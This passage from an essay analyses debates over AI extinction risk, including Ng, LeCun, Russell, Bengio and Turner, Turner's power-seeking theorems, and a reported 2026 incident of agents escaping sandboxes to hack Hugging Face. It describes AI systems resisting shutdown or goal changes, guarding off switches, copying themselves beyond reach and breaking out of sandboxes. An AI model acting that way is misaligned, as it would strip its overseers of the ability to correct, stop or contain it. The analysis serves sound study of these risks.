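Stuart Russell answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, based on a chapter of the book, argues that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. We would start work at once, because we couldn't say in advance how long it would take.

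This refutes the argument from distance, but not Ng's doubt that useful work was possible. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead and estimate its mass, so engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect and how much force it would take. In 2015 nobody could describe a future AI system with similar precision.

Russell also objects to the choice of Mars. The comparison sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas governments and companies already put huge resources into making AI more capable. He suggests a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Settlers would see overpopulation coming over generations, but they would need air on the first day. Ng and Russell therefore disagree about whether the danger from AI would grow slowly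 enough for people to deal with it after it appears, and neither analogy can settle that.

Russell's reply doesn't rely on AI arriving soon. The economist Robin Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's timeline of about 80 years, which Russell considered more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. Russell added that if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing, superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly. He also imagined an advanced alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. In TIME's retelling, humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. The analogy works only if superintelligent AI is coming and could be dangerous, which Ng would dispute.

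### Seat belts and airliners

In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation recorded in April 2023, Ng said that there may be "some sort of AGI" after another 30 or 50 years of exciting progress, and that he couldn't see how the proposed short pause would help so early on. LeCun had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. He granted Capability, but thought that discussing safety was premature until somebody had a blueprint. He asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that didn't exist, or safe jet engines before the airplane was invented. On Twitter he compared discussing AI safety to discussing airliner safety in 1890.

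As evidence that machines were still far from human intelligence, LeCun said that a person reading eight hours a day would need about 22,000 years to read the text that a language model trains on, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Like Ng's translation example, this shows that people learn from much less data than machines do, but not when machines will catch up.

The seat belt comparison works only if people can survive accidents and learn from them. LeCun himself pointed out that early cars lacked good brakes and seat belts, and that engineers and governments added them gradually. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, more than 70 years after Karl Benz built his first car. Many people died in the meantime, but no crash could kill everyone or stop engineers from improving the next model. If an AI system could do either, the history of the car would be a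 poor guide to AI safety.

The airliner comparison rests on the assumption that useful safety work has to wait for a design. This is partly true, since an engineer in 1890 could hardly have foreseen metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin of a jet. But some of the most important work came early. The Wright brothers learned to control gliders before they put an engine on an aircraft in 1903, and an aircraft that nobody could steer would have been of little use. Early work on AI might produce similarly basic knowledge about control, or it might miss problems that depend on the details of later designs.

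Ng accepts that precautions should sometimes come first. In the same conversation, he praised the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on containment rules for research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different organisms). He said that a new disease could plausibly have escaped from a laboratory, and that even the most powerful governments can't shut off a pathogen once it is released. He thought AI was different because governments can make companies shut down their servers. He also thought it implausible that, within the next several decades or maybe centuries, an AI could outsmart the billions of people who don't want it to harm them.

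So Ng would support early work on a danger that was plausible and hard to reverse, but he denies that AI is such a danger. His denial is an argument about Control. Russell had already replied to the point about shutting down, saying that a superintelligent system would have anticipated this and taken steps to prevent it. The question behind Conflict is whether such a system would have a reason to do so.

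### A worked example

Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 20 years of research, and there is a 10 percent chance of such AI arriving sooner than that. If researchers start now, there is a 10 percent chance they will finish too late. If they instead wait until they can see a design, and a design becomes visible five years before anyone builds the system, they will finish 15 years too late, whether the AI arrives in 30 years or in 300.

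Ng could answer that work done before any design exists may be worth very little. Researchers can see the design during the last five years before arrival, so their work in those years counts in full. The other 15 years' worth must come from earlier work. That takes 30 years if each early year counts for half as much as a year of work with a design, and 150 years if it counts for a tenth as much.

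| Value of a year's work before a design exists | Starting now is soon enough if AI is at least this far away | How late the work finishes if AI arrives in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 years | Not late |
| Half | 35 years | 2.5 years |
| One tenth | 155 years | 12.5 years |
| Nothing | Never soon enough | 15 years |

If early work is worth only a tenth as much as later work and AI arrives in 30 years, researchers who start now spend 25 years on early work and finish only two and a half years sooner than those who wait. Ng could reasonably say they should have done something else. But his claim that early work is nearly useless fits badly with his claim that the danger is centuries away, because over centuries even work of little value adds up. With 200 years to go, researchers who started now would finish in time even at that rate, while those who waited would still be 15 years late.

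If early work is worth nothing, everyone finishes 15 years late, and the only safe course would be to hold the system back for 15 years after it could have been built. Ng opposed a six-month pause in 2023, although no such system was in sight then. He told LeCun that asking competing laboratories to slow down was impractical and that a law forcing them to pause would be terrible policy.

His best response is to reject the assumption that the research takes 20 years. If five years are enough once a design exists, waiting does no harm. LeCun's view that engineers build a prototype and then fix its problems implies something like this. Neither side can measure how long the work would take, so whether to start now depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

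There is some evidence that early work can be useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI systems on human preferences, which they tested on video games and simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of it to train ChatGPT. In his conversation with LeCun, Ng praised the step from GPT-3 to models like ChatGPT as "real progress" in getting AI to behave well. Research published two years after the Fusion interview therefore helped with systems that nobody had yet designed. However, neural networks were already in wide use in 2017, and it is harder to name a similar practical result from earlier, more abstract work.

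By 2023 Ng had come to speak of safety research as useful. He told LeCun that doing more of it would be more constructive than a pause, and he favoured public funding for it.

### Forecasts since 2015

In 2010 Ng told Google's leaders that training neural networks with enough data and computing power could lead to AGI, and he has since told TIME that he was "quite bullish about AGI, even back then". His current estimate is long by the industry's standards. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports a February 2026 interview in which he said that AGI, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, was still decades away. The hundreds or thousands of years in the 2015 interview were his guess for when AI might turn evil, so we can't say that he has cut his AGI forecast from centuries to decades. But the research in the example above takes about as long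 as his current estimate for AGI.

His reasons have changed more clearly. In 2015 he pointed to the inefficiency of machine translation. In late 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it 'Limited'*, he pointed to the complexity of the recipes for training models. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, also complains that companies promise AGI within a few quarters by setting a much lower bar. He proposes a test in which a judge designs several days of work on a computer, for example learning to be a call centre operator and then taking calls. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. This would be a good way to check claims about AGI, but the risk argument doesn't require a system that could pass, because an AI that was bad at taking calls might still be dangerously good at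 breaking into computers.

Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI much sooner. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in October 2026 that it was two to three years away, after saying five to ten years the previous December. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that other outlets report different earlier estimates. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his figures with caution. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so he and Ng seem to disagree about more than a definition.

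Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further in November 2026, saying that superintelligence would arrive soon and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of it (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He was responding to an Anthropic employee's claim that its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet checked the proof, so it adds little to the case for now.

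Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds the slower view. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 he said AGI was at least a decade away and dismissed the industry's claims about its agents. Commentators treated this as a blow to the AI boom, though ten years would have been a very short timeline when Ng gave his interview.

These are all opinions about systems that nobody has built, and at least some of them must be badly wrong. But if researchers had begun 20 years of work on the day Ng talked about Mars, they would finish in 2035. That is early enough for Ng's current forecast, just early enough for Karpathy's, and six or seven years too late for Hassabis's.

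### Ng's position now

Ng's case against extinction risk no longer depends on the danger being distant. When researchers and company heads signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023, he wrote that he didn't get it, as Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'* reports. He gave his reasons that December. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* estimates the chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction in the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity at 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at 1 in 100, and the chance that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone at 1 in 100. Multiplied, these give 1 in 10 million.

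This calculation addresses the argument far better than the Mars remark did. Ng puts numbers on Aims, Control and the further step to extinction, and gives a reason for each. He also calls the calculation hypothetical and says some of its assumptions are debatable. None of the three numbers depends on when advanced AI arrives.

The weakest part is his reason for the 1 in 1,000, which is that today's systems are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But knowing what people want is different from pursuing it. Russell argued in 2019 that a machine might know its plan caused problems for people and still have no reason to mind. The second number is also doubtful if the other leading systems were trained similarly, since they might share the fault that made the first one go wrong. Someone who gave each step a 1 in 10 chance would get 1 in 1,000 overall,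 10,000 times Ng's figure.

In September 2026 Ng called extinction fears "much more science fiction than science". NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that he also blamed a "wave of PR", while accepting that AI brings real risks, including in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that Ng had barely changed his wording since 2023, and that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control alongside the engineering risks he takes seriously. The listing shows that lawmakers thought loss of control was worth preparing for, but not how likely it is.

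He made his latest full statement at a conference in New Delhi on 22 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said it was ridiculous for a business to claim that it could wipe out humanity, "because technology just doesn't work that way". That remark alone gives a listener nothing to check, but he also said that the Hugging Face attack had revealed engineering problems to be solved. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers can't control airplanes perfectly but have made them very safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and said "we are now in the middle of that process with AI".

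This is close to the opposite of what he said in 2015, when he compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody is working to fix. Ng now thinks the work of controlling AI is useful and under way, but he disputes that it could fail badly enough to kill everyone. Aviation supports him up to a point. It became safe because investigators could study the wreckage after a crash and airlines could ground other planes of the same type. Those conditions might not hold for an AI that resisted correction, or for a failure that left no one to investigate it.

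## "Nobody would build it that way": the dispute over self-preservation

In September 2019, LeCun posted a link on Facebook to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the essay he had written with Zador, which started a long public argument about whether an AI system would resist correction. Russell and Bengio joined in, and the thread became one of the few places where leading researchers on both sides argued about Conflict directly. Ben Pace copied it onto a public forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

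Besides their argument about evolution, LeCun and Zador offered evidence from animals in Scientific American. They wrote that elephants and orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live largely alone. They concluded that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They also cited Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person. Asimov is an odd choice to support their case, because many of his stories are about the trouble robots cause while obeying his laws.

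The elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, but a commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that the worry didn't depend on that desire. He argued that an AI trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with making money, "unless we do something special to counteract this". Olds told LeCun he had never seen him address this point.

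### The coffee robot

Russell then reduced the argument to a very small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent in reinforcement learning. Such a model lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. Russell's robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

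The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that this required "no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct", only the goal of fetching coffee. He thought nobody could refute this because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the person switches the robot off before it fetches the coffee. The robot's expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables the person or the switch. The gain is only 0.01, but an agent that maximises its expected score will take any gain unless something else in the score outweighs it.

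Russell had made the same point less politely in March 2017, in an interview with Maureen Dowd for Vanity Fair. He called the claim that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves "simply and mathematically false", because a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He added, "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms."

This time the worried side was accusing a pioneer of neural networks of not understanding. The remark adds nothing to the argument, and LeCun complained in the thread that Russell had called him stupid. Russell had also overstated his case. He said that "any goal whatsoever" would give a machine a reason to preserve itself, but a machine whose goal was to shut down promptly would have very little reason to. He also said that the robot would kill anyone who threatened it on the way to the coffee, which doesn't follow if it can walk round them.

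### LeCun's five answers

When Bengio asked LeCun to respond, LeCun said he fully understood the argument. He thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five reasons.

The first was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and people can turn it off. This limits Conflict more than it denies it, because it accepts that the robot has a reason to protect itself until then. It is a good answer for a single cup. But suppose the robot has to deliver a hundred cups, with a 1 percent chance before each one that somebody switches it off for good. It can expect to deliver about 63 if it leaves the switch alone, and all 100 if it disables it. Disabling the switch therefore gains it about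 37 cups, compared with a hundredth of a cup when it had only one to deliver. Many of the jobs that companies would most like to automate, such as running a factory, have no final task after which the instinct would disappear.

LeCun's second reason covered jobs like these. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without "some safeguard terms". An objective is a formula that adds up points, and a term is one item in the sum. He was denying Aims, since he expected the makers to write what they really wanted into the formula. In the coffee example, they could subtract 0.05 points for disabling the switch or the person. Pressing the button would then score 0.95, so the robot would choose to leave everyone alone and score 0.99. Any penalty above 0.01 has this effect. LeCun later compared the worry to saying that cars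 without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

But a penalty applies only to acts that somebody thought of. If the makers forgot about doors, and the robot can lock the kitchen door to keep people from the switch, locking it scores 1 and beats 0.99 again. The makers can add a penalty for doors, but any other harmful route they missed also gains 0.01. Russell worried about this gap between what people want and what they manage to write down.

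The penalty also has to be the right size. A penalty of 0.05 protects the switch when one cup is at stake but is far too small when disabling the switch gains 37. An enormous penalty can make the robot too cautious. If it loses a million points for touching the switch, a one-in-a-million chance of bumping into it carries an expected loss equal to the value of the coffee, and the robot may refuse to enter the kitchen.

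LeCun's third reason allowed for mistakes of this kind. He wrote that makers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to include a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He was denying Control, and programmers do fix most software this way. But in the coffee arithmetic, a mechanism for rewriting the robot's objective is another off switch. If there is a 1 percent chance that the makers will rewrite the objective so that the robot abandons the coffee, blocking the rewrite gains 0.01. LeCun didn't address this, though Bostrom had written in 2012 that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals. Later in the thread, LeCun argued that machines would be easier to correct than people because "we can physically modify their firmware", but this assumes the machine lets people do it.

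His fourth reason was that physics limits even a superintelligent machine. In comments included in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, he said that heat limits how much computing power fits into a given space, while energy and the speed of light limit how fast the parts can communicate. A smarter machine must therefore be larger and use more power, which makes it easier to attack. He added that a virus can kill a person despite being vastly less intelligent.

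This is also an argument against Control, and today's data centres fit his description well because they are huge, need enormous amounts of electricity and can't move. But it assumes that people realise in time that they need to attack, and that the system is still in one place. A program that had copied itself onto computers elsewhere would be a much harder target. Viruses are hard to get rid of mainly because there are so many copies of them.

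Finally, LeCun proposed building a second machine solely to neutralise the first. Given similar computing resources, it "will win every time", he wrote, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". He later described such machines as a police force with jurisdiction only over AI. A machine that only has to disable another may well have the easier job, but "always" is too strong. Somebody has to build it in time and give it comparable resources. They also have to get its objective right, although the second machine was meant to protect against failing to do that with the first.

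All five of LeCun's reasons address the argument. None relies on his authority, and the people he called stupid were imaginary engineers, not his opponents. All but the one about physics depend on predicting what people will choose to build. LeCun knew a great deal about what engineers can do, but that is different from knowing what companies will do.

### Zador's objection

Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that a robot that attacks people runs a considerable risk, because they may retaliate or may already have built protector robots to stop it. In the coffee example, if attacking carries a 2 percent chance of losing the coffee, it scores 0.98, and the robot does better to risk being switched off. He added that an all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded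 that killing everyone would almost never be the best plan.

Russell asked sarcastically whether 2 + 2 was no longer 4 just because changing one 2 to a 3 would change the answer. In the situation he had defined, pressing the button was the best plan. He called the idea of armed protector robots "frankly terrifying", and said that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador replied that if someone asks for two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 are a correct answer, but not a natural or likely one.

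Russell's example is enough to refute LeCun and Zador's claim that a machine without a survival instinct would have no reason to dominate anyone. The coffee robot has no such instinct and still has a reason to disable a person. Zador is right that one constructed example can't show how often real machines would be in that position. But his point about retaliation holds only while attacking people is riskier than leaving them alone, and that would change as machines became more capable. He also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he suggested the force field, because a robot that protects its off switch from its makers has already resisted them, even if it never hurts anybody.

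### Facebook's clicks

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that a coffee robot with the power to kill would need to know that coffee isn't worth a human life. She asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share people's values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered. In what he called the standard model of AI, engineers choose a fixed objective and treat it as correct. One example was social media software that selects whatever gets the most clicks. He didn't think anyone could work out the right objective in advance. He wanted machines to stay uncertain about what people value, and to avoid disturbing things whose value was unclear.

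Bengio then summarised the argument for both sides, and said it came down to whether people can handle the gap between what they want and what they tell machines to do. He wasn't sure they could, but thought it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and Russell might not. Neither side had given that figure, but people could agree on those odds and still disagree about what to do, because even a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives.

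Bengio also worried that even if engineers knew how to make AI safe, a single foolish or power-hungry person might release a dangerous system. The others had barely discussed this risk. In his view, the system wouldn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous.

LeCun replied that societies have always corrected misaligned objectives, through education and, for corporations, law. As an example, he said that Facebook, his own company, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also acted against clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. In his view, good practice required a way to change objectives quickly when problems appeared.

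Russell wrote that this "makes my point for me", since Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun had said that only very stupid people would put a wrong objective into a super-powerful machine. Russell argued that Facebook's platform wasn't especially smart but was enormously powerful, because so much of the world spent so much time on it, and the company had still given it a bad objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and people had taken measures to correct them.

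The example weakens LeCun's claim that only stupid people choose bad objectives, because Facebook employed some of the best engineers in the world, including him. But it supports his claim that makers can correct an objective afterwards. It doesn't test Conflict, because the software ranked posts and made no plans about the managers who might reprogram it, so it couldn't recognise a threat to its objective. If anyone had a reason to resist the change, it was the company, which made money from people's attention.

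Russell also challenged LeCun's claim that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". He said that nobody designed climate change, but fossil fuel companies pursued profit, foresaw global warming five decades ago, and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else. His example shows that people can cause enormous harm without designing it, and can know about it for decades without stopping it. It doesn't quite refute LeCun, because climate change probably won't kill everyone.

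Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable". In writing "somehow", he passed over the argument that had started the thread. Russell and Olds had both explained how a machine might come to resist people who want to stop it, and the same reasoning applies to people who want to change its objective. Bengio answered that more powerful agents can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and do more damage, leaving little time to react.

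LeCun also thought the discussion was premature, and would tell Ng so in 2023. He wrote that without even the beginnings of a design, they were "arguing about the sex of angels", a remark that opened The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019). The article also quoted Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had compared the worry to fourteenth-century people worrying about traffic accidents when they would have done better to think about hygiene. Robots at the time struggled to turn doorknobs. Russell answered that a badly chosen objective will do more harm when a future system pursues it more successfully, and that people can see this without knowing how the system will do it.

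### Turner's theorems

While the others argued, Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, was already working on a mathematical version of the question. He later called the debate "really, really confused". He thought everyone should have been discussing how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best plan, or that training will produce an agent that seeks power, given a particular environment and what we believe about the objectives the agent might have.

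*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) answered the part about best plans. In a simple case, an agent stands at a fork. One path ends with the agent switched off for good, and the other leads to three rooms, where the agent can stay in whichever it likes. Each of the four endings has a different reward, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. If we assign the four rewards to the endings in every possible order, being switched off gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, and the agent does better to stay on in the rest. With 99 rooms instead of three, it does better to stay on in 99 percent of them.

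The general result relies on a kind of symmetry. Suppose one path offers a matching copy of every ending on the other path, and perhaps some extra ones. Whenever an assignment of rewards favours the path with fewer endings, swapping the rewards between matching endings produces an assignment that favours the path with more. At least as many assignments therefore favour the path with more endings. Being switched off is a single ending that leads nowhere else, so for most assignments the best plan avoids it.

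Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as how well an agent can do on average across many possible reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each situation). If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one situation gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3. The extra option therefore helps on average, even before the agent's reward function is known. They also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, replacing its usual scoring with other possible reward functions. For most of these, the best plan still avoids running straight into a ghost.

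These results support Russell's position over the essay's, because the mathematics does not involve evolution or instinct. Turner and colleagues write that if such an agent maximised its average reward in the real world and was physically able to, it "would generally stop us from deactivating" it.

They acknowledge that the theorems cover only agents that plan perfectly in a world with a finite number of situations, where the agent can see everything that matters. Real tasks are rarely like that, and trained systems rarely find the best possible plan. Seeking power in their sense also needn't hurt anyone. For example, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. They say nobody yet understands formally when an agent's search for power takes power away from others.

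For the dispute with LeCun, the most important gap is that the theorems count every assignment of rewards equally, whereas engineers choose rewards on purpose. A result that holds for most reward functions may therefore not hold for the ones engineers choose. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to find one without bad incentives. LeCun thinks engineers will find one without much trouble, while Russell thinks they will learn only later what the objectives they wrote actually mean.

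Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed some of the restrictions in a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They grant that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and rely instead on "retargetability", which roughly means that someone can redirect a decision-making procedure towards many different outcomes by changing its settings. Most outcomes require the agent to be running, so most settings will tend to keep it running. This result covers far more kinds of system, but it still doesn't establish which settings developers will choose. Thorstad includes both papers' theorems among those he examines for their bearing on existential risk.

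Turner himself has since become more doubtful about applying such results to real systems. He now says it is a mistake to assume that a reward function specifies the goal of the system trained on it. If he is right, a proof about which plan earns the most reward may be of little use in predicting what a trained system will do.

Turner also found more merit in one of LeCun's arguments than Russell had. In the thread, LeCun had said that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, or else orangutans would try to dominate. Turner thought this claimed too much, because there could be other reasons why orangutans don't. But he thought a related question was a good one: why expect machines to turn out more like humans than like orangutans, when some fairly intelligent animals don't seek power and engineers will be trying to build machines that don't seek it either?

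Turner was right that the debate lacked a formal question, but "confused" seems a little harsh. LeCun had said fairly clearly that the disagreement was over whether people would give a powerful machine a bad objective that they couldn't then change. Counting all possible objectives can't settle that, because the answer depends on what companies do.

### "Horribly designed"

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each system in advance and it could not depart from its task. He said nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. By 2026 companies were running agents that could act on real computers over many steps, and some had left their test environments. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

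LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about these incidents when Forlini interviewed him for Fortune. He called them preventable, blamed the sandboxes, and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

He may well be right that the July incident was preventable. Programmers have isolated risky software from other computers for decades, so if the sandboxes were as bad as he says, better ones might have contained the agents. This fits his 2019 claim that there are many ways to protect people from a badly designed machine.

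But his case in 2019 also depended on people using them. He had dismissed Russell's argument as relevant only to a fantasy world in which engineers were brilliant enough to build a dangerous machine but foolish enough to neglect the safeguards. His own description of OpenAI fits that scenario on a small scale, since he said it built agents capable of breaking into another company and put them in sandboxes that were "horribly designed".

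LeCun could reasonably reply that OpenAI did build sandboxes, and that the agents were a long way from superintelligent. A company may be careless when it expects an accident to be embarrassing but much more careful when it expects one to be catastrophic, and it may learn from the embarrassment. But he would then be arguing only that people will stop being careless before it matters too much, not that nobody could be so careless, as he claimed in 2019. For that to be true, companies have to recognise when the stakes have risen, and not take the risk anyway because a rival is making progress.

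Others also blame bad engineering but draw less comfortable conclusions, since that explanation is reassuring only if one expects the engineering to improve. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Perfil remarks that he and LeCun agree about the cause, but LeCun concludes that there is nothing to fear and Bessent that the companies must answer for it. Forlini also mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who, that same week, named the labs' weak grasp of cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

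The July incident is much weaker evidence about self-preservation. In LeCun's account, the agents were following instructions, and he describes nothing like Russell's button, which an agent would press to keep people from stopping it. But Russell's robot was following instructions too. It was dangerous because of how well it pursued its task, not because it aimed to harm anyone. If an agent did have a reason to avoid being switched off, LeCun's remaining answers would all require people to reach it, whether to rewrite its objective, attack its hardware or send another machine after it. People would have a much better chance of doing that if the agent were still inside the sandbox.

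## "It's just next-token prediction"

LeCun and Russell were arguing about machines that nobody had built. After ChatGPT made language models famous, critics of the risk argument could point to a real machine and a simple fact about how engineers make it. "It's just next-token prediction" is short for an argument that goes roughly like this.

1. Engineers train a language model to predict the next token.
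2. So predicting the next token is all it does.
3. So it can't understand anything, make plans or have aims of its own.
4. So it isn't dangerous.

Everyone in the dispute accepts the argument's opening line as a description of pre-training. The rest is a deflationary claim (that a system is "just" some simple process and therefore lacks an ability people attribute to it), followed by a conclusion about safety. The argument engages the case for risk, because if language models can't plan, Capability fails for them, and if they have no aims, Aims fails too. Its merit also doesn't depend on who makes it, so it is a much better reply than Pesenti's remark about Musk, though each inference it introduces with "so" needs a separate defence.

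### Parrots and predictors

Few people have defended the whole argument. The claim that models can't understand comes mainly from the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors. They argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained on text has no access to the meaning because the text contains only the form.

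They had an explanation for why the output seems meaningful anyway. People understand each other by guessing at beliefs and intentions, and they do this automatically, even with text by a stranger. A reader therefore supplies the coherence that seems to be in the model's sentences. In their description, a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.)

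"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a warning about the harms of language technology. It says extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment boards with convincing posts. It also describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors addressed catastrophic risk two years later, when the open letter called for a six-month pause. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they called "powerful digital minds" imaginary. They said that talk of such minds distracts from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and that it misattributes agency, because accountability lies with a system's builders rather than the system itself.

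The point about distraction concerns priorities, as Ng's did. The point about accountability is right, but someone can accept it and still worry about AI risk. OpenAI was responsible for what its agents did to Hugging Face, but that responsibility didn't prevent them from doing it. The statement does deny Capability by using the word "imaginary", but it gives little reason beyond the parrots paper's warning that people read too much into fluent text.

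Others also defend the claim that a model only predicts the next token. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". But Shanahan added that next-token prediction turns out to be enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen. He thinks this makes the models more remarkable and doesn't limit what they can do.

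Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish between the two slogans, which people often use interchangeably. Parrots mimic sounds rather than predict words, and a system that predicts words might in principle use their meanings to do so.

The three philosophers write in the same paper that if everyone were convinced that AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why anyone should think they might pose an existential threat. They don't examine this step from prediction to safety, because they reject the premise that the systems are "just" predictors.

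### Three things the phrase can describe

"It only predicts the next token" can describe a model's training objective, the way it produces output, or the computation inside the network. The description is correct for the pre-training objective and nearly correct for the output.

Producing output one piece at a time doesn't mean thinking only one piece ahead. A chess player makes one move at a time, and we don't conclude that the player never considers the move after. (LeCun draws a different conclusion from the way models write, that small errors accumulate over a long answer, which concerns how reliable they can become.)

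The network's computation is harder to determine. Suppose the training text contains "36 + 59 = 95", and early in training the model gives "95" a probability of 0.01 after the equals sign. The penalty is about 4.6. If the probability later rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.1. Training favours any computation that lowers the penalty, and does not specify how the network should arrive at the answer.

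The model could memorise the sum. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a large network could store them all. But text also contains longer sums, prices, dates and tables of figures, and a method that works for many of these reduces the training penalty more than a list that works for a few. The prediction "95" alone doesn't show whether the model remembers the sum, works it out, or does something no person would think of, so researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to find out.

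### What researchers found inside

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues published a well-known early example of interpretability research, the study of what a trained network computes internally. They trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained a second program to work out from the network's internal numbers which squares were empty and which held a black or white disc, and it was usually right. When they changed those numbers to represent a board on which one disc had changed colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on that board.

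So a network trained only to predict the next move had also learned to keep track of the board. The implications for chatbots are less clear. Othello has a few fixed rules, and a list of moves determines the position of every disc, while a newspaper article leaves most of the state of the world undetermined.

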